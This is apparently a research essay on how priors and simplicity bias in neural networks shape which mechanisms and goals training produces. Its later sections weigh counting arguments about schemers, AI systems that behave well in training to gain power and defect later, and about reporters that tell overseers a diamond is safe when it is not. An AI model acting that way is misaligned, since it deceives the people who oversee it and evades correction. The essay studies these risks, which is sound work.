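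The share of correct networks among those that fit the training data is a ratio of two probabilities. Both level off as networks become very wide and approach the Gaussian limit, so the share levels off too. Its final value depends on how strongly the outputs for training and test inputs are correlated in that limit. In the matrix problem these correlations are zero, so the share ends up at chance level.

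The conditional fraction can rise or fall with width before it levels off. In the two-by-two example, it is 1 at width one and then falls. Binary networks with 64 hidden units may still be far enough from their limit that doubling the width raises it, while Peleg and Hein's networks may already be close to their limit. This would reconcile the experiments, but nobody has tested it by sampling one architecture over a wide range of widths and dataset sizes.

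### Where gradient descent departs from sampling

On images, gradient descent finds better networks than a random draw from those that fit the training data. One reason is that it keeps changing the weights after the network first fits. With the usual loss for classification, these changes make correct answers more confident, which tends to move the boundary between the categories away from the training images. Peleg and Hein found that the margin, the distance from the training images to this boundary, grew strongly with width under SGD and only slightly under guess and check. When they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved nearly all of them.

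The comparison can reverse when the target is the parity of an unknown subset of twenty bits. Buzaglo and colleagues' bound guarantees that guess and check with a network of 1,000 hidden units generalises from about 49,000 examples, though the expected number of guesses could be as high as 10^2,139. Gradient descent takes far fewer steps but may get almost no guidance from the same data.

With squared error, the target affects the gradient for a weight only through the correlation between the correct outputs and the change in the network's output when that weight changes. The 2^20 possible parities are all uncorrelated with one another, and for any suitably scaled function of the inputs, the squares of its correlations with them add up to 1. A typical correlation is therefore 1/√(2^20), or about 0.001. Random variation in 49,000 examples produces correlations of around 0.0045, more than four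 times as large, so for most parities the first step of training is mostly noise.

The signal can be much stronger if the target depends on only a few bits, as in the experiments in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, where wider networks succeeded more often. Width can therefore help training find a correct network even if it doesn't change the share of correct networks among those that fit the training data.

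Sampling also does better than gradient-based training on arithmetic tasks. In "grokking", a network fits its training examples early but starts to generalise only after much more training. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this with cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass instead of a crystal. Gradient-based training can reach a low loss so quickly that it gets stuck among networks that don't generalise, even though most networks with that loss do. Sampled networks had a larger advantage here than in the four tasks that Yang and colleagues studied.

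Sampled and trained networks can also differ after both have learned the task. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that did modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and made them memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks still had about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, had about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, meaning they spread the computation over more independent directions.

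## Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

Most of the results so far count functions. A function's prior fraction includes all the mechanisms that produce it, so the fraction can stay the same while one mechanism becomes rare and another replaces it.

### How the probability divides

The smallest and/or trees for XOR have three gates and come in two kinds. One computes (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y). The other computes (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y). Swapping left and right branches gives eight trees of each kind, so 16 of the 10,240 trees with three gates compute XOR. XOR's prior fraction at this size is therefore about 0.16%, split equally between the two mechanisms.

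These two mechanisms stay equally common in larger trees. Swapping AND with OR and x with NOT x throughout turns every tree of one kind into a tree of the other kind with the same number of gates.

The division can shift with size if one mechanism reuses an intermediate result. If u is a XOR b, the parity of a, b and c is (u OR c) AND (u NAND c), so two gates each need a wire that carries u. In a randomly wired circuit, as before, one shared gate or two separate gates can supply u. Suppose each gate in the layer below computes u with probability 1/100, independently of the others. The probabilities that both wires carry u, in chances per million, are as follows.

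| Width of the layer | One shared gate | Two separate gates | Total | Shared gate's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 | 92% |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 199 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 1% |

Widening the layer from 10 to 10,000 gates makes the shared mechanism a thousand times rarer and the duplicated one about 11% more common. The total probability of parity falls about elevenfold and levels off, so the pessimists are right about the shared circuit but not about parity itself.

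This method works because every gate in the circuit has a known type, so we can tell which mechanism the circuit contains. The units of a neural network don't have known types.

### Many explanations for one network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the field's usual standards single out one mechanism. They trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of k units to compute logic gates. Because the networks were small, the researchers could run a nearly exhaustive search, which they did in two directions.

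- Starting from the network, they deleted units and connections and kept every subnetwork that still computed the right function by itself. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each remaining unit that agreed with its activations.
- Starting from the algorithm, they took formulas for the function and looked for units that could play the part of each intermediate step. To test a candidate, they recorded the units' activations on one input and pasted them in while the network processed another. The candidate passed if the output always changed as the formula predicted.

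In one XOR network with k = 3, the first search found 85 working subnetworks with an average of 536 gate assignments each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second search tried only two formulas. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As k went from 2 to 5, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.

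Counting these explanations overstates how much some of them differ. Méloux and colleagues list every match for another XOR network, where four of 56 formulas fit. Two of the four, "OR and NAND" and "neither AND nor NOR", use the same units and differ only in which activations count as 1. Other matches reflect real redundancy, since two different units in that network both track OR.

These counts are of explanations for a single weight setting, so their growth with width doesn't make any mechanism more common in the prior. But they do complicate dividing a function's prior probability among mechanisms. If one network counts as running two formulas, it adds to the prior fraction of both, so the mechanisms' fractions can sum to more than the function's. For example, if every XOR network fitted both formulas, each formula would have the whole prior fraction of XOR.

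Alternative circuits for the same behaviour may be less common in real models than in toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for them in real models and often finds them where a model has low confidence in its answer, but less often where its confidence is high.

### Clocks and pizzas

The best-studied case of competing algorithms is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two algorithms that both start by placing the numbers on a circle.

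The clock algorithm adds angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. Adding angles in this way requires the network to multiply features of the two inputs.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and works out which "slice" of the disc it lies in. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. But the signal is weak when the midpoint is near the centre. It has 26% of its full strength for 10 and 3, and is zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. Networks compensate by using several circles that space the numbers differently.

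Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Networks with strong attention learned the clock algorithm, those with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, and some seemed to contain both. Between widths of 32 and 512 units, wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm, so widening a network could change its algorithm from clock to pizza while its answers stayed the same.

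Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped all the units that respond to the same frequency (each frequency corresponds to one circle) and studied each group as a whole. In the first layer after attention, clock and pizza networks both had the flat disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses, and so did a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding or mixing them, had a different shape. That shape was a torus (the surface of a ring), and the disc is a flattened version of it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm. The networks they trained all had 1,024 units per layer, so their experiments don't show the effect of width.

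In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) regard clocks and pizzas as two ways of carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 together determine its remainder modulo 91. Each frequency in a network likewise narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, though only approximately, and combining several frequencies leaves one candidate.

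Width and architecture still affect the details. In wider layers, fewer units mixed two frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input encoding used about n/2 frequencies for addition modulo n. With another layer or a trainable encoding, the number of frequencies was smaller and grew only as the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends on how finely mechanisms are distinguished.

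Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026) found that networks learned the same frequency-based algorithm under every training method that led to generalisation, but the number of units they used varied greatly. With the Adam optimiser, a layer of 256 units used the equivalent of 154 equally active units, and a layer of 2,048 used the equivalent of only 332. When every unit received a training signal of equal strength, the numbers were 254 and 2,046. Sager and colleagues still treat the pizza algorithm as separate, and none of their networks used it.

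All these networks were trained, so the results don't give the prior probability of each mechanism. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) comes closer to calculating this. In its idealised networks, the units respond to the inputs in cosine or square waves with random shifts, and the probability of perfect accuracy approaches 1 as the hidden layer widens. However, the proof assumes these waves and doesn't show how improbable they are under ordinary random weights.

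### Combining permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third, subject to a few conditions. Another group operation combines two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects into the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations.

Two earlier accounts of networks trained on this task seemed to conflict. In one, the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. In the other, its units sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as the 24 permutations that move the first object to the third place. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the units do both, because the matrices permute a small set of vectors. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) extends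 the coset account to networks that follow a sequence of moves, and relates their partial accuracy to the size of the classes they distinguish. For example, a network that can only narrow the answer to a class of 24 permutations will guess it correctly one time in 24.

Wu and colleagues also explain why networks learn some matrices more often than others. Two kinds of four-by-four matrices can represent the permutations of five objects. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 units for one kind and 100 for the other, and networks learn the first kind much more often. Across all the kinds of matrices, the smaller the set of vectors a kind needs, the more often networks learn it. This looks like a simplicity bias among mechanisms for the same function, though it is again a result about training.

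### Is there a fact about which algorithm a network runs?

In an online discussion, Evan Hubinger argued that counting arguments about AI should count algorithms instead of functions. Nora Belrose suspected that this relied on three assumptions, all of which she rejected. The first is that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network implements. The second is that such an algorithm is more like a Boolean circuit or a Turing machine than a neural network. The third is that one can count these algorithms separately from both networks and functions.

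Mechanistic realism is the opposing view that a network does implement a particular algorithm. Realists usually define implementation through causal abstraction, which roughly requires a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that changing the activations or the corresponding variables has matching effects on the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) replies that recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't always enough, because two mirror-image explanations can be equally simple, as the two kinds of XOR tree are.

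In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, every network matches every algorithm for its function, so the definition can't rule any of them out. The proof assumes, among other things, that a layer's activations are different for every input. A complicated enough translation can then recover the input from the activations and compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. In one experiment, such translations made randomly initialised language models perfectly match an algorithm for identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, even though the models couldn't do the task.

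Requiring the translation to be linear removes the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. A realist could instead rely on the complexity of the translation. Sutter and colleagues found that a perfect match required simpler translations as training progressed, which suggests a real difference between trained and random networks, even if it is one of degree. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction itself does not allow for degrees, which makes partly correct explanations hard to handle.

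Wu and colleagues offer another standard, that a good explanation should make it possible to prove quickly that the network is accurate. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. The coset explanation on its own gave no useful guarantee for any of them. It had seemed to pass causal tests, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from those tests on a network where they knew the explanation was false.

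These views differ on whether a function's prior fraction can be divided among mechanisms. If every network runs exactly one algorithm, the fraction is split among the function's mechanisms without overlap, as in the table for parity. If Belrose is right, only functions and sets of weight settings have well-defined prior fractions. Under Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted definition, every algorithm for a function has the function's whole prior fraction.

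A claim that a mechanism becomes rarer as networks grow needs a rule for which weight settings count as implementing it. The rule is partly a matter of choice, and a different rule could give a different trend, but once a rule is chosen, the prior fraction is definite. Someone who doubts that there is a single true algorithm can therefore still accept a result about, say, all networks that match a given circuit under linear translations.

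### Where the difference shows

Two mechanisms for the same function give the same answer to every input, but they can respond differently to changes in the network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in each of two networks, the one they classified as a clock still had 100% accuracy, while the accuracy of the one they classified as a pizza fell to 91.4%. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, networks that spread the computation over more units were more robust to the loss of random units. Networks that used fewer units learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by putting their unused units to work.

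Two mechanisms can agree on all the training data and still differ on new inputs. Suppose a network takes three input bits, a, b and c, and should output a XOR b, but c equals a XOR b in every training example. The training inputs are then 000, 011, 101 and 110. A mechanism that computes a XOR b and one that copies c both fit these four examples, but they disagree on all four remaining inputs.

The prior strongly favours the shortcut in this case. Among large and/or trees with three variables, 3.1% copy c and 0.019% compute a XOR b, so the copy is about 160 times as common. Making the trees even larger hardly changes this ratio. Adding irrelevant inputs increases it, because by Kozik's law the prior fraction falls as 1/k² for the copy and as 1/k⁵ for the XOR, where k is the number of inputs. When k is large, doubling it multiplies the ratio by about eight.

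Copying c and computing a XOR b are different functions of the three bits, so we can compare them without knowing which algorithm a network runs. A single example in which c differs from a XOR b would rule out the copy. With 784-pixel images or ordinary text, nobody can test every input, and the examples that would separate two mechanisms may never appear in training or testing. Researchers then have to look inside the network, and what they find depends partly on their standard for identifying a mechanism. The same difficulty arises with goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it.

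## Whether intended goals become rarer in larger AI systems

An AI system can do well in training because it has the goal its developers intended, or because it has a different, long-term goal and behaves well to gain the power to pursue that goal later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls the second kind of system a schemer. Both kinds can get the same reward, the score that training increases, so the training data may not be enough to tell them apart.

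### Counting the goals that fit training

Carlsmith illustrates the counting argument with a system rewarded in training for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly one attempt at a task.

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It has to value gold coins in the episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
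2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, as long as scheming is a good way to achieve it.
3. So more schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

This argument is about the conditional fraction, since it counts only systems that do well in training. It therefore avoids the mistake of arguing from the rarity of good goals among all goals. Carlsmith compares that mistake to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

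The "strict" version of the argument moves from step 3 to step 4 by treating every individual system with high reward as equally probable. Carlsmith doubts that this is a good approximation. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob had dinner. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants doesn't matter much. Training could likewise favour a class of systems, even one with few members.

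Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument, though he calls it unprincipled and informal. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to expect something else. Overall, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks would produce a schemer, if the resulting system is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, and understands its own situation.

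Carlsmith also points out that training can overcome very long odds. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training could halve the number of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps would be enough. A large training run may have more than a million. But a step can only do this if it favours non-schemers, and schemers that get exactly the same reward would survive any number of steps. Carlsmith hopes that they won't get the same reward, because a schemer has to spend effort working out when to behave well and when to defect.

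### A parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training data. By the parody's reasoning, there are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so we should expect training to produce one.

They apply this to a network trained on 992 examples to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. A typical one of these functions correctly answers only one in 19,999 new problems, but real networks trained on this task generalise.

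Belrose and Pope use experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. The experiments produced "poisoned" networks, like the one whose volume Scherlis and Belrose estimated. These networks did no better than chance on new images, and they were often close in weight space to networks that generalise. The experiments don't measure how much of weight space the bad networks occupy.

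Belrose and Pope say both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference. They consider whether the principle could be defended by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" that drove all its behaviour, we could spread our probability evenly over the slot's possible contents. But they argue that networks trained as a whole are unlikely to have such a slot, and that goals are descriptions of patterns in behaviour rather than hidden causes of it. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

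In a reply posted under the essay, Carlsmith accepts that hazy reasoning would have given overfitting a high probability, but doesn't think this was unreasonable before anyone had evidence. If we learned that Bob played golf last week, although his city has ten cinemas for every golf course, we would know that counting cinemas was a poor guide to his leisure, but little about which restaurant he likes. To infer that training doesn't produce schemers from the fact that it doesn't overfit, we need to know what property makes training avoid overfitting, and whether schemers lack it. A leading candidate is simplicity, and schemers may be simple.

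Carlsmith also defends the idea of explicit goals. People buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there, and they mentally represent that goal. An AI that plans as well as a person could have goals in the same sense, whether or not it stores them in a distinct component.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, whose own counting arguments Carlsmith discusses, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Suppose the training data lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while a vast number fit the data and then leave it. But by the padding argument, far more programs compute the line than memorise every point, because memorising leaves fewer bits free to vary.

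In the addition example, storing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits, because each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums. If a program that can add takes 1,000 bits, then programs that add outnumber programs that store the answers by about 2^13,000 to one, at any fixed length with room for both. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise.

This reply is convincing as a defence of counting in general, but it also shows how scheming differs from overfitting. A network that memorises needs more bits for every example it stores, while a schemer doesn't have to store anything about the examples. It can work out the right behaviour each time from its goal and its knowledge of the training process, and its goal may take no more bits to specify than the intended one.

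In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a commenter treats counting and simplicity as two ways of describing the same thing. A specification that sets the goal to helpfulness is longer than one that sets it to whatever is in memory, so fewer programs satisfy it.

Suppose that the intended goal takes g bits to specify, and that nearly any goal would lead to scheming. Those g bits can then take almost any value in a schemer, but a schemer needs s additional bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour in training. If everything else is the same, schemers outnumber systems with the intended goal by 2^(g − s) to one under a uniform prior over programs of a fixed length. If g is 50, the odds are about a million to one in favour of scheming when s is 30, and about a million to one against it when s is 70.

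Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in the discussion that Hubinger's argument assumed a single non-scheming goal that gets high reward, but there may be many goals closely correlated with reward. If there are m of them, each taking about g bits, we have to divide the ratio by m. Some of these goals won't be exactly what the developers wanted, but they could still be safe in practice.

Belrose rejected this approach for neural networks because they don't search over programs of different lengths. Belrose thought the right measure was the distribution of the initial weights. Hubinger was also willing to count over weight settings, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do it effectively.

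*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay by Alex Turner, argues this point. Turner uses the same parody as Belrose and Pope but identifies a narrower error, which is to count functions. A repaired argument, in Turner's view, would have to estimate the volume of weight space that leads to scheming, including all the ways to implement the same behaviour. Turner argues that if nobody can estimate those volumes, Hubinger's counting arguments can't have been about them, and the case for scheming loses a common argument. A commenter replied that Hubinger and others had never endorsed counting functions.

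Turner is right that the argument is unfinished, but no one knows enough about weight space to use it to show that schemers are rare, either. The two sides are also partly discussing different systems. Turner disputes the claim that scaling up language models and lightly adjusting them with human feedback will produce schemers, and he explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate is for goal-directed systems trained on long tasks.

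### What changes with size

In the formula above, the total length of the program cancels out, so size matters only if it changes g, s or m.

Carlsmith gives a way to estimate g. An AI that understands the world already represents concepts such as honesty and reward, so giving it a goal may only require pointing to one of them. With 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average, and doubling the number of concepts adds at most one bit. If a larger system had 2^50 concepts instead of 2^30, and every concept were equally likely to become its goal, any particular goal would be about a million times rarer.

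In that case the intended goal clearly becomes rarer with size, but only if all concepts are treated alike. An efficient code gives important concepts short pointers and obscure concepts long ones, so adding thousands of obscure concepts hardly lengthens the pointers to important ones. As Carlsmith notes, the intended goal and the reward are especially prominent in training, which may make them easy to point to. If specifying the intended goal takes 10 bits and the extra reasoning that scheming requires takes 30, the odds against scheming are about a million to one.

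Carlsmith considers the space a pointer takes up tiny. If each bit takes one weight, a 50-bit pointer uses one twenty-billionth of a system with a trillion weights. But under a prior in which every extra bit halves a system's probability, 50 extra bits make it about 10^15 times less likely. The first calculation applies if simplicity matters because it frees up weights for other uses, and the second if training resembles a random draw from the systems that fit the training data, as the volume hypothesis suggests.

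The number of extra bits needed for scheming, s, could fall as systems become more capable. A small network has no use for long-term planning or knowledge of its own training, so scheming would require a lot of new machinery. A system that runs large projects needs most of that machinery for its work. The commenter who compared counting to simplicity makes this point about powerful AI in general. Random networks almost never have the ability to deceive, but anyone asking about a powerful system already assumes that training has produced such abilities. This is probably the best argument that size favours schemers, though it depends on capability rather than the number of weights.

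### Do larger networks prefer simpler mechanisms?

In the same discussion, a reader asked why networks with more weights generalise better if simplicity is what makes them generalise. Hubinger answered that larger networks are, paradoxically, more biased towards simplicity, and gave two reasons. The first is that a larger network has access to algorithms that need more computation, so simplicity matters more relative to speed. The second is that if simple explanations tend to be true, a method generalises well to the extent that it favours them, so the better performance of larger networks shows that they favour simple explanations more.

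An invented example shows how the first reason could work. Suppose two mechanisms both fit the training data. One takes 100 bits to specify and 60 steps to run, and the other takes 120 bits and 10 steps. If each layer carries out one step, a network with 20 layers can only contain the faster mechanism. A network with 100 layers can contain both, and by the padding argument, the simpler one would then be about a million times as common.

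This depends on depth, because a wider layer does more things at once but doesn't add steps. It also assumes that random networks behave like random programs, which is Bushnaq's unproved conjecture. Results for actual networks are mixed. Under mean-field scaling, a wider network favours small circuits more strongly, but deep tanh networks with large weights lose most of their bias towards simple functions. A larger search space is therefore not enough to strengthen that bias.

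The second reason uses the performance of trained networks as evidence about the prior. When Peleg and Hein widened their networks, those trained by gradient descent improved, but random networks that fitted the same data didn't. The benefit of width can therefore come from training. Belrose and Pope's observation that wider networks usually generalise better counts against the parody as a prediction about trained networks, but it also can't show how the prior changes with width.

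Simpler functions don't always generalise better either. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found several tasks for which the usual bias towards simple functions is unsuitable, including some regression tasks and tasks with tabular data. They searched for new activation functions for these tasks, and the ones that worked better biased the networks towards more complex functions.

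*Inductive biases stick around*, an earlier post by Hubinger, makes a related claim based on double descent, in which test error rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its data, then falls as the network grows further. The post argues that if training roughly favours simplicity, then among networks with no training error, the larger ones are simpler. The claim is about an "essential complexity" that leaves out the noise in the weights. Hubinger doesn't think it holds for the shortest program that reproduces the weights, because they contain a lot of noise. Testing the claim would require a way to measure essential complexity, and the result would still describe trained networks.

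Even if larger networks are more biased toward simplicity, the stronger bias makes the intended goal more probable only if that goal is simpler than the alternatives. If an unintended goal is 10 bits simpler than the intended one and each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the unintended goal is about a thousand times as probable. If a larger network doubled the strength of the bias, so that each extra bit divided the probability by four, the unintended goal would be about a million times as probable.

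### The simplest goal that fits

The intended goal is often not the simplest one. In the earlier example of a network that should compute a XOR b, copying the third input was about 160 times as common among large formulas as computing the XOR. Teney and colleagues also list shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy but unreliable clue, as a case where the simplicity bias does harm.

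A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

The commenter takes this as evidence against the claim that developers can't get what they train for. A huge number of strange goals also fitted the mixed episodes, but they were presumably more complicated than "get the coin", and the agent didn't learn them. The same seems to be true of the many useful things networks already do. For example, language models trained to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages.

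This is good evidence that training often finds the intended behaviour once a few examples rule out the simple alternatives, but it may not apply to schemers. The game-playing agent could not detect that it was in training, so an episode with a moved coin could expose the wrong goal. A schemer that recognised it was in training would fetch the coin in that episode too. More examples of the same kind would then not favour the intended goal over the schemer's, whatever the size of the network.

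The best answer to this is that a system can't behave well for strategic reasons before it understands that it is in training, so until then training penalises a long-term goal whenever that goal reduces reward. Carlsmith suggests strengthening this effect by testing the system hard on difficult cases before it reaches that understanding. If the intended goal is already in place by then, the number of possible schemers matters much less. This answer depends on the path training takes, which a count of the final systems leaves out.

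### A reporter that has to grow with the model

So far, we have assumed that the intended mechanism has a fixed complexity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, suggests that the mechanism's complexity might increase with the size of the AI.

Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there. Its developers add a "reporter", a part that answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the vault?", and train it on answers from people who have watched the camera footage. Two kinds of reporter would do well. A direct translator finds the answer in the AI's internal state. A human imitator predicts what a person would say after watching the footage. They agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator reports the theft, but the imitator answers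 that the diamond is safe.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* restates the problem that the translator, which the developers want, could be much more complex than the imitator. A larger AI may represent the world in more detail and in less familiar terms, and the translator has to decode all of it. The imitator doesn't have to grow with the AI, because the people it imitates stay the same.

Let N be the number of weights in the AI, and suppose the translator takes a + bN bits while the imitator takes a fixed number of bits, c. The translator is simpler as long as

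N < (c − a)/b.

For example, let a be 1,000 bits, b one bit per thousand weights and c a million bits. The preference then flips from the translator, which is the intended mechanism, to the imitator at 999 million weights. If every bit halves the probability, the flip is sharp. With 900 million weights, the translator is 2^99,000 times as probable as the imitator, but with 1.1 billion, less than a quarter more, the imitator is 2^101,000 times as probable as the translator.

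All the numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of linear growth. If the translator could find what it needs through pointers to the AI's existing concepts, its complexity might grow with the logarithm of N. If that complexity were 1,000 + 1,000 × log2(N) bits, a translator for an AI with a trillion weights would take about 41,000 bits, and it would stop being the simpler mechanism only at 2^999 weights. An optimist can therefore accept the set-up and still expect the translator to be simpler in any network that anyone could build.

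The imitator's size may not be fixed either. An AI that has learned a lot about people may already contain a good model of human judgement, which an imitator could reuse. The imitator would then shrink as the AI improved, and the preference could switch to it even if the translator never grew. Whether reuse shrinks the imitator or the translator more is an empirical question.

Better training answers would help, but perhaps not enough. One example with misleading footage and a correct answer rules out a model that imitates ordinary viewers, but not one that imitates the better-informed people who gave that answer.

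Another idea is to penalise computation, since the translator may need less of it than an imitator that reproduces a person's reasoning. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives a reason to doubt that this works, which is that the translator has to beat every other possible reporter, including a table that stores all the answers. Suppose each step of computation adds a penalty of λ bits, and the candidates are as follows.

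| Reporter | Bits | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 3,000 | 100 |
| Human imitator | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Table of answers | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The imitator has the lowest total penalty when λ is below 2, the translator when λ is between 2 and about 10,000, and the table when λ is higher. But if the translator's length grows with the AI and the other two stay the same, the translator's range shrinks, and it disappears once the translator reaches about 910,000 bits. A speed penalty can therefore delay the flip but not prevent it.

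Hubinger's claim about simplicity is compatible with the argument about reporters, since his claim is about how strongly a network prefers simple mechanisms and the argument is about which mechanism is simpler. If both were right, growth would make the intended reporter less likely, both by making it relatively complex and by increasing the penalty for complexity.

### Selection and priors in later work

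*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats an AI's patterns of thought as the result of both an implicit prior over patterns and selection by training. Training selects a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. "Motivation" here is only a way to describe and predict what an AI does, and it can be as small as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one, so the model doesn't require a goal slot.

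As the post notes, this resembles Bayesian updating. We can multiply the prior odds of two motivations by how strongly training favours one over the other. Suppose a schemer's extra reasoning makes it 1% less likely than a well-intentioned system to survive each round of selection. After 1,000 rounds, its odds relative to the well-intentioned system fall by a factor of about 23,000. It would take about 3,450 rounds to cancel a prior advantage of 50 bits. If the two behave identically, selection leaves the prior odds unchanged.

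A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on the motivation behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. Even an exact prior over weight settings wouldn't capture such changes. One commenter on the original post thinks further work on the prior would be fruitful and asks for more experiments.

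Most existing evidence about the prior itself concerns simplicity, and neither of the two studies described here is about goals. Berchenko argues from worked examples that simplicity bias and good generalisation don't depend on the training method, which suggests that they come from the prior. Teney and colleagues changed the bias by changing the activation function, which also suggests that it comes from the network's design, though they judged the results by the performance of trained networks.

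The experiments that do involve goals or deception are about training. Besides the game with the coin, Hubinger cites work in which researchers planted deceptive behaviour in language models and found that safety training didn't remove it. Turner replied that planted deceptive reasoning may be easier or harder to remove than deceptive reasoning that arises by itself. The experiment also starts with a schemer-like system, so it can't measure how common such systems are in the prior.

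None of these sources measures how the probability of a goal changes with network size. A small experiment looks feasible. Researchers could take a task with an intended rule and a shortcut, such as a XOR b and the copied input, draw random networks of several widths and depths, keep those that fit the ambiguous examples, and count how many follow each rule. Repeating this with gradient descent would separate the effect of size on the prior from its effect on training. These experiments wouldn't settle the question for schemers, because networks small enough to sample this way can't reason about their own training.
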